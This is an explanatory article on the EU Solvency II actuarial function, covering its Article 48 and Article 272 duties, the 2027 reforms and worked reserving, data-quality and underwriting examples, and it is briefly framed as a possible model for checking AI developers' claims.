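# The Solvency II actuarial function as an independent technical check, and as a model for AI developers

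## What is an insurer's actuarial function, and why does EU law require one?

The actuarial function is the role within an insurance company of checking the company's own estimate of what it owes its policyholders. Actuaries, who use statistics and financial mathematics to estimate future payments, usually do this work, either as employees or as consultants. They review the methods and data behind the estimate, compare earlier estimates with what later happened, give opinions on the risks the company takes on and the insurance it buys for itself, and report to the board at least once a year. Article 48 of the Solvency II Directive (2009/138/EC), the main EU law on the financial soundness of insurers, requires the function. The directive has applied since January 2016 and exempts only some very small insurers.

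Outsiders also struggle to check AI developers' estimates of what their advanced models can do and whether the safeguards hold, which is why an insurance rule is relevant to AI governance.

### The largest debt is an estimate

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. A motor insurer that sells a policy this year may still be paying for a crash victim's care in 2060. A life insurer that sells a pension to a 65-year-old does not know whether the customer will live to 70 or to 100. Most of the liabilities on an insurer's balance sheet are therefore forecasts.

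Managers gain when that forecast is low, because a low figure raises this year's profit, leaves more room for dividends and bonuses, and makes cheap policies look profitable, so the company can cut prices and grow. The error comes to light only as claims arrive, perhaps after the managers have left. A growing insurer can even pay old claims out of new premiums for years while it is insolvent. EU lawmakers know that spare capital tends to go to shareholders and managers. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which amends Solvency II, they asked insurers to consider not spending capital freed by lighter requirements on shareholder distributions or management bonuses. Managers sometimes prefer a high estimate, which can defer tax or build a cushion for a bad year, but the low estimate is the one that puts policyholders at risk.

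Solvency II calls the amount an insurer must hold for its obligations to policyholders the technical provisions. They normally have two parts.

The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of future cash flows on existing contracts, discounted to today. For example, an insurer might estimate that an injury claim payable in a year has a 70% chance of settling at €10,000, a 25% chance of settling at €40,000 and a 5% chance of ending in a €300,000 court award. The weighted average is 7,000 + 10,000 + 15,000 = €32,000, or about €31,000 after discounting at 3%. The unlikely court award accounts for nearly half of that. An analyst who left it out because the company had never lost such a lawsuit would get about €17,900 before discounting, and each step of the calculation would look reasonable.

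The risk margin is the addition that another insurer would need in order to take over the obligations. The other insurer would have to lock up capital against the chance that claims exceed the best estimate, and would want a return on it. The margin is the present value of that return:

$RM = c \times \sum_{t \geq 0} \dfrac{SCR_t}{(1+r_{t+1})^{t+1}}$

Here $c$ is a yearly cost-of-capital rate fixed in law, currently 6%, $SCR_t$ is the capital that the obligations will require in year $t$, and $r$ is the risk-free interest rate for the relevant maturity.

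An insurer's own funds are roughly its assets minus its liabilities, and they absorb losses before policyholders are affected. The law requires insurers to hold enough own funds to meet the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which is meant to cover all but a one-in-200 loss over the next year. It also sets a lower Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR). As own funds fall from the SCR towards the MCR, the powers of the national supervisor, which licenses and oversees insurers, grow from demanding a recovery plan to withdrawing the licence.

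The table shows how these quantities interact for an invented insurer. The second column gives the balance sheet as managers report it, and the third shows the same company if its obligations are really 5% larger.

| € million | As reported | Provisions 5% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best estimate | 860 | 903 |
| Risk margin | 40 | 42 |
| Technical provisions | 900 | 945 |
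| Own funds | 100 | 55 |
| Solvency Capital Requirement | 60 | 60 |
| Own funds as a share of the requirement | 167% | 92% |

In this example, provisions are nine times own funds, so underestimating them by 5% removes 45% of own funds (5% × 9) and takes a company with a comfortable surplus below its legal requirement. (The example ignores tax, and the requirement itself would probably rise a little.) If provisions were only twice own funds, the same error would remove 10%. An insurer's solvency therefore depends more on the accuracy of that estimate when its provisions are large relative to its own funds.

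Underwriting and reinsurance decisions also affect these lines. Underwriting is the choice of which risks to accept, on what terms and at what price. If the price is too low, the new policies add more to the provisions than they bring in as premiums. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy from other companies. If €50 million of the assets above is money the company expects to recover from reinsurers, and the contract turns out not to cover the claims, the loss is as large as the one in the table.

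Policyholders cannot check an insurer's calculations, and a supervisor who receives the figures some weeks after year-end cannot redo every insurer's calculations from the claim files. People inside the company can, because they have access to the files, the models and the claims staff. This is the practical case for a check inside the insurer alongside outside supervision. The 2025 amendments reflect a similar view. Their preamble describes an insurer's system of governance as an important factor in its financial health, and they add governance to what supervisors must verify as part of financial supervision. The European Parliament and Council also pointed to insurance failures in the single market since Solvency II began to apply, but they concluded that supervision needed to be more consistent across countries and did not single out actuarial work.

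### The nine tasks

The full text of Article 48 stands in EIOPA's *Actuarial function*, a page in the online rulebook of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, the EU body that issues guidelines on insurance and reviews the work of national supervisors. In plain words, the function must:

- (a) coordinate the calculation of technical provisions;
- (b) make sure that the methods, models and assumptions in the calculation are appropriate;
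- (c) judge whether the data are sufficient and good enough;
- (d) compare best estimates against experience, that is, set past estimates beside what later happened;
- (e) tell the board how reliable and adequate the calculation is;
- (f) oversee the calculation where the insurer has too little good data for a standard method and falls back on approximations or case-by-case estimates;
- (g) give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy;
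- (h) give an opinion on whether the reinsurance arrangements are adequate;
- (i) help the risk-management system to work, above all the risk models behind the capital requirements and the insurer's "own risk and solvency assessment" (ORSA), in which it judges for itself what risks it runs and how much capital it needs.

The first six tasks all concern the technical provisions and are strongly worded. For example, the function must "ensure" that the methods are appropriate. On underwriting and reinsurance, it only gives an opinion. Nothing in the list lets it block a policy, a reinsurance contract or a dividend. Even on the provisions, its formal route is to inform the board, which then decides. Tasks (a) and (b) also partly conflict, because a person who coordinates a calculation and then vouches for its methods is partly judging their own work. How far that weakens the check depends on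 the rules on independence and how insurers apply them.

Article 48(2) requires the people who carry out the function to know enough actuarial and financial mathematics for the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's risks, and to be able to demonstrate relevant experience with "applicable professional and other standards". A small insurer that sells only pet cover therefore needs less expertise than a life insurer with fifty-year guarantees. The Directive does not require a particular qualification or membership of an actuarial association, although a country may.

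The actuarial function is one of four key functions, or control functions, that Solvency II requires insurers to have. The other three are risk management, which identifies and monitors the insurer's risks as a whole; compliance, which monitors whether the insurer follows the law; and internal audit, which examines whether the other controls, including the actuarial function, work. Each function has a named person responsible for it, who in the actuarial function is called the actuarial function holder.

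### Where the rules come from

Lawyers sort the EU rules into levels. Level 1 is the Directive, which sets the duties in general terms and which each country has to write into its own law. Austria did this in its Insurance Supervision Act 2016, and the list of tasks in *Actuarial function*, a page by the country's Financial Market Authority (FMA), follows Article 48 almost word for word, with the opinions on underwriting and reinsurance merged into one item. Level 2 is Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35, a set of detailed rules from the European Commission that binds insurers without national legislation. Its Article 272 turns the nine tasks into specific checks and requires the yearly written report to the board.

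EIOPA's guidelines form Level 3. They do not bind as a law does, but national supervisors must make every effort to follow them, and a supervisor who does not intend to must tell EIOPA why. In practice, the guidelines settle questions that the upper levels leave open. The Actuarial Association of Europe's response, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), gives an example from the capital rules. The Delegated Regulation does not specify whether an insurer must count certain tax liabilities that would arise only in a crisis. Under a guideline, insurers should count them, and an insurer that left them out would report a lower capital requirement.

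National supervisors add their own requirements, for example on who may hold the post and what the holder must send the supervisor. Actuarial associations also set professional standards for their members. These bind the individual actuary, who can face discipline from the profession as well as from an employer.

### What changes on 30 January 2027

Solvency II is going through its first full revision. Member States have until 29 January 2027 to write Directive (EU) 2025/2 into national law, and the new rules apply from the next day.

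The amendments do not change Article 48, so the nine tasks stay the same. They go from a new Article 45a, on climate scenarios, directly to a rewritten Article 51, on public reporting. The Level 2 amending text is Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269, which came out on 18 February 2026, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). Its full title, as given in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation of 29 October 2025*, lists technical provisions, own funds, capital requirements, reporting, proportionality and group solvency, among other subjects, but not governance or the actuarial function. A change to Article 272 therefore looks unlikely, though an adjustment for small insurers could come under "proportionality".

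The rules around the function do change:

- Insurers must appoint different people to the four key functions, and each function must work independently of the others.
- Insurers that qualify as "small and non-complex", a new legal class, may let the holder of the actuarial function also run risk management or compliance, or sit on the board, provided that they manage conflicts of interest and the person can still do each job. Other insurers can ask their supervisor for the same permission. Nobody may combine the role with internal audit.
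- An insurer that replaces a key-function holder must give the supervisor its reasons, and supervisors gain an express power to have an unfit holder removed.

The same reform requires Member States to introduce an external audit of the Solvency II balance sheet, with exemptions for small and non-complex insurers and for some captives (insurers that cover only their own corporate group), according to *Solvency II Reform* (2026) by the Irish law firm William Fry.

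The calculations that the function reviews will also change. The cost-of-capital rate in the risk margin falls from 6% to 4.75%. For the invented insurer above, that alone would cut the margin from €40 million to about €32 million and raise own funds from €100 million to about €108 million, with no change in what the company owes its customers. A "lambda factor" also shrinks the later years' terms in the formula. EIOPA (2026) expects it to reduce the margin on long-term liabilities and make the margin less sensitive to interest rates, and has revised its guidelines on valuing technical provisions to match. The amended Regulation also warns insurers against relying too heavily on past data for climate-related risks. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) agreed with the principle but argued that it should apply to every material risk, and that actuaries already combine past experience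 with expectations about the future.

The least settled part of the reform is Level 3, EIOPA's guidelines. EIOPA (2025) had said that these should be cut to what is "strictly necessary" for sound and consistent application of the law. In April 2026 EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening 13 more sets, including the guidelines on the system of governance, which include some on the actuarial function. The proposal would delete around 83 of 294 guidelines (28%), according to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe. EIOPA's reasons were either that the revised law already covers the point or that supervisors and insurers already routinely follow the practice.

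The Actuarial Association accepted the first reason and doubted the second. It argued that supervisors may follow a practice well because a guideline tells them to, and may stop as staff change. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, was also wary. In *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), it pointed out that deleting a guideline does not reduce the burden when the duty behind it remains in the Directive or the Regulation, and that small insurers and newcomers may lose a useful explanation. Neither body defended any governance guideline. On those guidelines, the actuaries commented only on an outdated passage about how long past offences count against a person, and the insurers only on some outdated examples about computer services. Since the duties in Articles 48 and 272 would remain after any deletion, the more likely harm is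 that supervisors in different countries come to interpret them differently.

The consultation closed on 8 July 2026. The *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026) from the Irish law firm Dillon Eustace, covering July to September, reported that EIOPA aimed to cut the guidelines' length by at least 25% without lowering supervisory expectations. It gave a start date of 30 January 2027 for the revised guidelines but reported no final version. At the end of September, *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro*, from the Spanish trade outlet Inese, reported that EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third. The article does not list the sets, so it is unclear whether the governance guidelines are among them.

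## How does the function check the technical provisions and the data behind them?

The actuarial function follows the calculation of the technical provisions from the claims records to the final figure, tests how far the figure moves when an assumption changes, and checks a year later how far off it was. The rules are in Article 272 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35, which EIOPA reproduces in its online rulebook. Paragraphs 1 to 5 cover the technical provisions, paragraphs 6 and 7 the opinions on underwriting and reinsurance, and paragraph 8 the yearly report to the board. Guidelines 46 to 49 in EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance* add detail, though their wording may change as EIOPA shortens the guidelines.

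An invented motor insurer serves as the example throughout, with all amounts in millions of euros.

### From six payment totals to a reserve

The table shows how much the insurer had paid by the end of 2025 for accidents in each of the last three years. The totals are cumulative, so the 150 in the first row includes the 100 to its left.

| Accidents in | Paid by end of first year | Paid by end of second year | Paid by end of third year |
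|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2024 | 110 | 170 | |
| 2025 | 130 | | |

The cells are empty where the date had not yet arrived. Actuaries call this a claims triangle, and they often fill it in with the chain-ladder method, which extends each row by the growth in the rows above it. The growth from one column to the next is a development factor:

$f_1 = \dfrac{150+170}{100+110} \approx 1.524 \qquad f_2 = \dfrac{165}{150} = 1.10$

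For 2024 accidents, the insurer expects to pay 170 × 1.10 = 187 in total, so 17 remains. For 2025 accidents, it expects to have paid 130 × 1.524 ≈ 198 by the end of 2026 and 198 × 1.10 ≈ 218 in total, so 88 remains. If it has finished paying for 2023, the total still to pay is about 105, which insurers call the reserve, before discounting.

The arithmetic takes minutes, but the method gives a good answer only if later claims develop as the earlier ones did, and six numbers are too few to show that. Article 272(2) therefore requires the function to assess whether the methods and assumptions suit the line of business and the way the insurer manages it, given the available data.

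### Does the figure follow the valuation rules?

Under Article 272(1)(a), the function must assess whether the technical provisions are sufficient and ensure that their calculation is consistent with the valuation rules in Articles 75 to 86 of the Directive. Under Guideline 47, it should also identify any inconsistency and propose a correction (Better Regulation, *Section 9*, 2015, a copy of the guidelines in an online legal library).

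An actuary who compared the 105 with those rules would find that it is not yet a best estimate. Several things are missing:

- The insurer expects to pay 85 in 2026 and 20 in 2027. At an interest rate of 3%, with each payment at the end of the year, those amounts are worth about 101 today.
- The insurer will also have to pay the claims handlers and lawyers who settle these claims.
- A customer who bought a policy in October 2025 has cover until October 2026. The best estimate includes the accidents that the insurer expects in those months, less any premiums still to come.
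- The triangle contains no trace of outcomes that have never occurred, such as a court ruling that would let injured drivers claim more for future care, but the weighted average has to include them.

The function also has to object when the best estimate is too high. The best estimate is an average without a safety cushion, so adding 10 "to be safe" departs from the rules as much as leaving out 10. Solvency II puts the cushion in the capital requirement, where supervisors can see it.

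When an insurer has too little good data for a reliable method and falls back on an approximation, Article 272(1)(d) requires the function to ensure that it uses the most appropriate one. The motor triangle contains such a case, although its numbers don't show it. The triangle stops after three years, and the calculation treats every claim as settled by then, but some crash victims will need payments for decades. If a further 2% of each year's cost were still to come, the reserve would rise by about 11, from 105 to 116. The insurer cannot estimate that 2% from its own three years of records. It would have to use figures from other insurers or from its reinsurers, and the function would have to judge whether those companies' customers and claims are similar enough. Article 272(1)(f) covers this kind of evidence, requiring the function to consider information from financial markets and generally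 available data on underwriting risks, and to ensure that the assessment takes them into account.

Article 272(1)(h) covers options and guarantees, which matter mostly in life insurance. A pension contract might let customers turn their savings into a lifelong income at a rate the insurer fixed in 1995. While market rates are higher, few customers use the right and it costs the insurer little. If market rates fall below the fixed rate, the right becomes valuable and most customers use it. An insurer that valued the contract using a single forecast in which rates stay high would put the cost at zero. The function has to ensure that the calculation covers the scenarios in which the guarantee costs money and makes realistic assumptions about how customers behave in them.

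### Are the data accurate, complete and appropriate?

Article 82 of the Directive requires insurers to have procedures to ensure that their data are appropriate, complete and accurate, and Article 19 of the Delegated Regulation defines these terms. Data are accurate if they contain no material errors, are consistent over time and are recorded promptly. They are complete if they go back far enough to show trends and cover every relevant group of risks, and if the insurer has not dropped relevant data without a reason. They are appropriate if they suit the purpose, reflect the insurer's actual risks and fit the assumptions of the method.

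Promptness is on the list because a backlog of claims can distort the estimate. Suppose several claims handlers left in autumn 2025, and invoices worth 11 were still waiting on 31 December. The first total for 2025 would then be 130 instead of 141. The chain-ladder method multiplies this total by 1.524 × 1.10 ≈ 1.68, so it estimates a final cost of 218 instead of about 236. The backlog lowers the estimate by 18 and makes 2025 look more profitable.

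A routine check would miss this. Actuaries normally compare the total of the triangle with the payments in the company's accounts, and here the two would agree, because the money had not left the bank. The function would have to look at something other than payments. It could compare the number of claims customers reported in 2025 with the number the insurer closed, or ask the claims manager how many invoices were waiting at year-end and whether that was normal. A closure rate well below that of earlier years would be a warning sign.

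Article 272(1)(c) then requires the function to ensure that the insurer deals properly with the limitation. The simplest remedy is to add the 11 back before applying the factors. If nobody knows the size of the backlog, the actuaries could use a method that does not depend on payments, such as starting from the claims handlers' own estimate for each open file. Article 20 of the Delegated Regulation requires the insurer to document the limitation, whether and how it will fix the problem, and who is responsible. The insurer must also keep the original data, without which nobody could later check whether the 11 was right.

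Under Guideline 48, the function should assess whether internal and external data meet the Solvency II standards and, where relevant, recommend longer-term changes to the insurer's procedures. In the example, it might recommend that the claims department report the value of waiting invoices every month.

Article 272(3) also requires the function to assess whether the insurer's computer systems sufficiently support the actuarial and statistical procedures. If a system overwrites each claim's running total whenever the insurer makes a payment, it will produce the right balance today, but nobody can use it to rebuild the triangle as it stood a year ago. If a system does not record the type of claim, the function cannot separate risks that behave differently, which is another of its checks.

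### Do the claims belong in one triangle?

Article 272(1)(e) requires the function to ensure that the insurer identifies homogeneous risk groups, meaning sets of obligations similar enough to estimate together. The motor triangle mixes at least two kinds of claim. Garages send bills for damaged cars within weeks, but the cost of an injury is known only after treatment and sometimes a court case. The next table splits the same totals between the two kinds, with forecasts for the end of 2026 in the last row.

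| Accidents in | Damage, first year | Damage, second year | Injury, first year | Injury, second year | Total, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80 | 88 | 20 | 62 | 150 |
| 2024 | 85.5 | 94 | 24.5 | 76 | 170 |
| 2025 | 94 | 103 (forecast) | 36 | 112 (forecast) | 215 (forecast) |

In both earlier years, damage payments grew by a factor of 1.1 and injury payments by a factor of 3.1. But the injury share of the first-year total rose from 20% in 2023 to 28% in 2025. An actuary who worked with the two groups separately at the end of 2025 would have forecast 215 for the end of 2026. The single triangle gives 198 because its factor comes from years when injuries were a smaller share.

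Splitting the data too far also makes the factors unstable. An insurer could separate young drivers from old ones and cities from villages until each triangle contained only a few dozen claims and a single bad crash moved the factor. How far to split is a judgement that the function has to be able to defend.

### How uncertain is the estimate?

Article 272(1)(b) requires the function to assess the uncertainty in the estimates, and Article 272(5) requires the information given to the board to cover the sources and degree of that uncertainty. In the example, the development factor of 1.524 is an average of two observations, 1.50 for 2023 and about 1.545 for 2024. If the 2025 accidents developed like those of either year, they would end up costing between 214.5 and 221. That range is far too narrow to present as the uncertainty, because two years of data are very little evidence of how much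 the factor can vary.

The Regulation also requires a sensitivity analysis, in which the actuaries change one assumption and recalculate. With a first development factor of 1.6 instead of 1.524, 2025 accidents would cost 130 × 1.6 × 1.10 ≈ 229 instead of 218, and the reserve would rise from 105 to 116, or about 10%. Raising the other factor from 1.10 to 1.15 is a smaller change but would add about 18, because that factor applies to both 2024 and 2025 and to larger totals. That factor is also based on a single year of experience, so the assumption with the least evidence has the most influence on the result. A board would probably not guess this from the total.

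Article 272(5) requires the analysis to cover the sensitivity to each of the major risks behind the obligations, so a list of altered factors is not enough. Few directors have a view on whether a factor of 1.6 is plausible. They can more easily discuss its effect if they are told that the insurer would pay 78 in 2026 on the previous year's accidents instead of 68, about 15% more. The actuaries can then ask whether repair prices and court awards could rise by that much, and what would have to happen first. The result doesn't show how likely the rise is. The size of the change tested is also a judgement, and an actuary under pressure could keep it small.

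### What happened a year later?

The actuarial function compares the estimate with what the insurer later pays. By the end of 2026, the insurer has paid 187 on 2024 accidents, as it expected, but 215 on 2025 accidents instead of the expected 198. If the last factor is still 1.10, the 2025 accidents will cost 215 × 1.10 = 236.5 in total, up from the earlier estimate of 218.

Last year's reserve of 105 was therefore about 18.6 too low. The insurer has already paid 16.9 of this and now expects to pay the other 1.7 in 2027. An insurer with own funds of 100 would lose nearly a fifth of them, before tax and discounting. The sensitivity test with a factor of 1.6 would not have prepared the board for this loss, because it implied payments of 208 by the end of 2026.

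Under Article 272(4), the function must review the quality of past best estimates and use what it learns to improve the current ones. It must compare observed values with the estimates and draw conclusions about the data, assumptions and methods. Article 83 of the Directive requires the insurer to adjust its methods or assumptions if the comparison shows a systematic deviation. Under Guideline 49, the function should report material deviations to the board, identify their causes and, where needed, propose changes.

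The cause matters because the insurer must now estimate the cost of a new set of accidents. Suppose it has paid 140 so far on accidents from 2026. The next table gives four possible reasons for the surprise, each of which fits the payment totals.

| What happened | Where the function would look | Final cost, 2025 accidents | Final cost, 2026 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer cleared a backlog of 11 left over from 2025 | Waiting invoices at the end of 2025 | 236.5 | 235 |
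| Injuries became a larger share of claims and will stay so | Payments by type of claim | 236.5 | 255 |
| Claims handlers settled cases sooner than before | Number of closed claims and the average payment | 218 | 235 |
| A few very large awards came in by chance | A list of the largest payments | 235 | 235 |

If the handlers just paid sooner, the extra 17 would have been paid in 2027 anyway, and the final cost of 2025 accidents has not changed. This is why Article 272(2) mentions the way the insurer manages its business. A decision to settle small claims quickly can make a payment triangle misleading even when every number in it is correct.

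An actuary who added the new totals to the triangle and recalculated, without finding out what went wrong, would get a development factor of 535 ÷ 340 ≈ 1.574 and a cost of 242 for 2026 accidents. That figure does not match any of the four explanations. It is too high if the cause was a backlog, and 13 too low if it was a lasting shift towards injuries.

The yearly growth was 1.50 for 2023 accidents, 1.545 for 2024 and 1.654 for 2025. A steady rise is more typical of a trend than of chance, though there are only three figures. Managers may favour faster settlement as the explanation because it calls for the smallest change to this year's accounts, so the function should check the number of closed claims and the average payment before accepting it.

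In life insurance, the same comparison often uses deaths. Suppose an insurer expects 1,000 of its pensioners to die in a year and 940 do. The survivors will collect their pensions for longer, so the provisions may be too low. If deaths are roughly independent, chance typically moves the count by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a gap of 60 is a reason to investigate. With 100 expected deaths and 94 actual ones, the gap is proportionally the same, but chance typically moves the count by about 10, so the actuaries can learn almost nothing from it. A small insurer may therefore learn slowly about the accuracy of its estimates, even if it makes this comparison every year.

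### Why did the total change?

Article 272(1)(g) requires the function to compare and justify any material differences in the calculation from year to year. Under Guideline 47, it should also explain the material effects of changes in data, methods or assumptions between valuation dates. If the claim files confirm that injuries have become a larger share of claims, and the function proposes a factor of 1.654 for 2026 accidents, the undiscounted reserve changes as follows.

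| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reserve at the end of 2025 | 104.9 |
| Payments in 2026 on 2024 and 2025 accidents | −102.0 |
| Shortfall in last year's estimate | +18.6 |
| 2026 accidents, with last year's factors | +94.7 |
| Effect of raising the factor from 1.524 to 1.654 | +20.0 |
| Reserve at the end of 2026 | 136.2 |

The breakdown separates the cost of a new year's accidents, the correction of an old mistake and the change of assumption. The change of assumption accounts for 20, and the directors can question it. A director who saw only that the reserve had gone from 105 to 136 might attribute the rise to growth in the business.

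The breakdown will be especially useful in the first valuations under the amended rules. According to Debevoise, the amendments change the risk margin, the volatility adjustment (an addition to the discount rate that dampens the effect of swings in bond markets), and the method for extending interest rates to very long maturities. These changes could lower an insurer's provisions in 2027 while its claims get worse. Unless the function reports the effect of the new rules separately, the fall could hide the deterioration.

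### What does a good report contain?

Under Article 272(8), the yearly report to the board must document all the function's tasks and their results, clearly identify any deficiencies and recommend remedies. Article 272(5) requires the function to give the board a reasoned analysis of how reliable and adequate the calculation is, and to clearly state and explain any concerns about the adequacy of the provisions. These instructions are broad, and an insurer could follow them on paper with a long account of its methods and one sentence saying that the provisions are adequate.

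Actuarial associations have tried to prevent this with professional standards. The European model is *ESAP2* (2021), which national associations adopt with their own changes. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *Actuarial Standard of Practice INS-1, Actuarial Function Report* (2023) incorporates most of the 2021 revision and is mandatory for members who prepare the report. The Actuarial Society of Finland's *Finnish Standard of Actuarial Practice 2* (2016) has the same structure and much of the same text.

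Both standards aim for a report that its readers, above all the board, can rely on to a high degree. They require the report to state the function's conclusions on the adequacy and reliability of the provisions, along with the sources and degree of uncertainty. The actuaries must identify who wrote the report, and explain what controls the insurer has over its data and why they are comfortable with those controls. They should point out unusual methods, say where two methods gave materially different results, and set out the material judgements behind the assumptions. Where they relied on other people's work, they should say how they satisfied themselves that it was sound.

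In a good report on the motor insurer at the end of 2026, the function would begin with its conclusion that last year's reserve was 18.6 too low, mainly because the share of injury claims was growing. It would give the reserve under the old and the new factor, and say that the choice between them changes this year's result by 20. It would show the split by type of claim and give its reasons for rejecting the other three explanations, including who supplied the figures on waiting invoices. It would warn that the factor for the last year of payments is still based on only two years of accidents, and that the calculation allows for no payments after the third year. It might recommend estimating damage and injury claims separately from now on, and obtaining market data on long-running injury claims by a given date.

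Both standards suggest that the commentary on past estimates separate random variation from deviations that call the data, methods or assumptions into question. The report should disclose any material judgement made in separating them. In the example, an actuary who attributed the 18.6 to a few large awards would have to say so in the report, and a director could ask to see the awards.

Under both standards, the report "must" give the results of the sensitivity analysis and flag any concerns about how well the comparison against experience works, but it only "should" disclose what the function found when it reviewed past estimates. In the Irish text, "should" still binds the actuary unless the action would be inappropriate or disproportionate, and the actuary must explain any material deviation from the standard. The Finnish text makes a similar exception and says that the actuary should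 disclose the omission and give the reason. Leaving out an embarrassing comparison would in any case be hard to reconcile with Article 272(8), which requires the report to include the results of every task.

The two standards differ on a few points. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland requires members to consider who else may receive the report. The report should state that the insurer may give it to the supervisor, and it must make clear that nobody should use it for unintended purposes. When methods or assumptions change materially, members should also keep enough documentation for another qualified actuary to understand the work and assess the judgements. The Actuarial Society of Finland instead expects the function to discuss its conclusions and recommendations with management while it finalises the report. This can catch factual errors, but it also lets managers argue for softer wording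 before the board reads the report.

Both standards allow the report to be delivered in several parts at different dates. *Summary of papers on Actuarial Function Report (AFR) and Actuarial Function Holder* (Thomson and Franken, 2017), a survey of guidance for the Actuarial Association of Europe, gives an example from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. For 2016, Lloyd's asked its syndicates for the sections on technical provisions and risk management by 27 May, and for the opinions on underwriting and reinsurance by 1 November. This lets the board read about the provisions while the year-end figures are still recent. But a later part may rest on figures that have since changed, so under the Irish standard, the parts as a whole should not be materially wrong or out of date.

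Thomson and Franken found the guidance from national regulators consistent. The Dutch Actuarial Association still issued extra guidance in February 2017 to supplement the European model. It aimed to make members' reports better and more uniform, and it required them to report more.

The board is free to reject a recommendation, so the standards rely on follow-up. After submitting its report, the function should ask the board for feedback, and in the next report it should record whether the board accepted each recommendation and how far the insurer has carried it out. If the motor insurer's directors rejected the proposal to estimate injury claims separately, the function should record their refusal in the following year's report, beside the new comparison of estimates with payments.

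## What do its opinions on underwriting and reinsurance add?

Most of the actuarial function's work concerns policies that the insurer has already sold. A comparison against experience can show that last year's policies were underpriced, but the insurer must still honor them. The opinions on underwriting and reinsurance extend the review to policies the insurer has yet to sell and to the reinsurance that will share their cost. If the opinions arrive in time, the board can act on them before prices and contracts are settled.

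The examples again use invented insurers, with amounts in millions of euros unless stated otherwise.

### How a low price becomes a low reserve

An insurer sells a year of motor cover for 100. It expects to pay 72 in claims and 25 in expenses, which leaves a profit of 3. The next year it cuts the price by 10%, to 90, to keep its customers. If the same drivers renew and expenses don't change, it expects to lose 7.

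The provisions can hide this loss. At the end of the year the insurer has paid only a small part of the claims, too little for a reliable forecast, so actuaries often estimate the newest year's claims by multiplying the premium by the share that normally goes on claims. With last year's share of 72%, they get 90 × 0.72 = 64.8. This is 7.2 too low, so the insurer reports a profit of 0.2 in a year when it lost 7. An actuary who knew about the price cut would have used 72 ÷ 90 = 80%.

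Reviewing the provisions also helps in judging prices. The motor insurer that expected its 2025 accidents to cost 218 later had to raise that estimate by about 8.5%, to 236.5. If a pricing team relied on an equally low estimate for the policies above, claims would come to 78 instead of 72, and the profit of 3 would become a loss of 3. The people who review the provisions are among the first to find out that an estimate was too low.

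Williams, Anzsar and colleagues made the same argument in *Application of the Solvency II actuarial function to general insurance firms* (2015), written for a working party of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the UK professional body. In their view, an actuary needs to understand past underwriting to judge the provisions, and the provisions give insight into current underwriting, so the two tasks should reinforce each other. The Central Bank of Ireland, the country's insurance supervisor, has made this an expectation. Under its *Guidance for (Re)Insurance Undertakings on the Head of Actuarial Function Role* (2016), the holder should identify important links between underwriting, reinsurance and provisions, and highlight any known inconsistencies. For example, an insurer whose business plan assumes claims of 72% of premiums while its provisions assume 76% would need to explain the difference.

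### Are the premiums high enough?

Article 272(6) of the Delegated Regulation sets the minimum content of the opinion on underwriting. It must include conclusions on:

- whether future premiums are sufficient to cover claims and expenses, given the underlying risks and any options and guarantees in the contracts;
- the effect of inflation, legal risk, sustainability risk, changes in the mix of business, and "bonus-malus" systems, which raise or lower a customer's premium according to past claims;
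- anti-selection, the tendency of a portfolio to attract or keep customers who are riskier than average.

The Commission added sustainability risk in 2021. It covers environmental, social and governance events that could make investments less valuable or claims more expensive, such as more frequent hailstorms.

Inflation can quickly remove a thin margin. Suppose the insurer that charges 100 assumed that repairs and medical care would cost the same next year as today. If they cost 5% more, claims are 72 × 1.05 = 75.6, and adding expenses of 25 brings the total to 100.6, which turns the profit of 3 into a loss of 0.6. The price breaks even at claims inflation of 3 ÷ 72 ≈ 4.2%. This is probably the most useful number to give the board, because directors can compare it with how fast garages and hospitals are raising their charges. If claims take two years to settle, the 5% applies twice, claims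 reach 79.4 and the loss is 4.4. Interest earned on the premiums before the insurer pays the claims would offset some of this, but the price would then depend on interest rates, and the opinion should include that dependence.

A bonus-malus system can have a similar effect without anyone deciding to cut prices. If the average discount for claim-free driving rises from 40% to 42% after a few lucky years, premium income falls from 100 to about 96.7 (100 × 58 ÷ 60), which is less than the 97 the insurer still needs.

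Anti-selection raises an insurer's average claims cost when lower-risk customers leave. Suppose the insurer charges every driver €1,000 and spends €250 per policy on expenses. Half of the drivers are careful and cost €540 a year in claims, and the other half cost €900, so the average is €720. A competitor that can identify the careful drivers offers them cover for €850, and half of them accept. Careful drivers are now a third of those who remain, and the average claims cost is €780. The insurer loses €30 on each policy, although no driver has become more dangerous. If it raises its price to €1,030, more careful drivers will probably leave.

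Anti-selection is difficult to measure in practice. According to *How to get more value from your Actuarial Function Reports*, a guide by the actuarial consultancy LCP, some opinions describe it to the board as a minor risk without giving evidence, a description that may be wrong when the business is expanding. LCP suggests simpler questions that a board can follow, such as whether a newly hired underwriter will bring an entire portfolio with them, or whether the insurer is growing by relaxing its terms.

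The Central Bank of Ireland's guidance lists many more topics than the law requires. It covers all material lines of business in every territory, and the holder should say when competition is causing some of them to miss their profit targets. The holder should also consider how the insurer controls departures from the technical price, the price its own model produces. An insurer with a sound model can still lose money if its sales staff routinely match competitors' offers. Other topics include the size of cross-subsidies, where one group of customers pays for another's claims, and any conflict between the underwriting policy and the business plan. The Central Bank does not expect the holder to repeat checks of controls that belong to risk management or internal audit.

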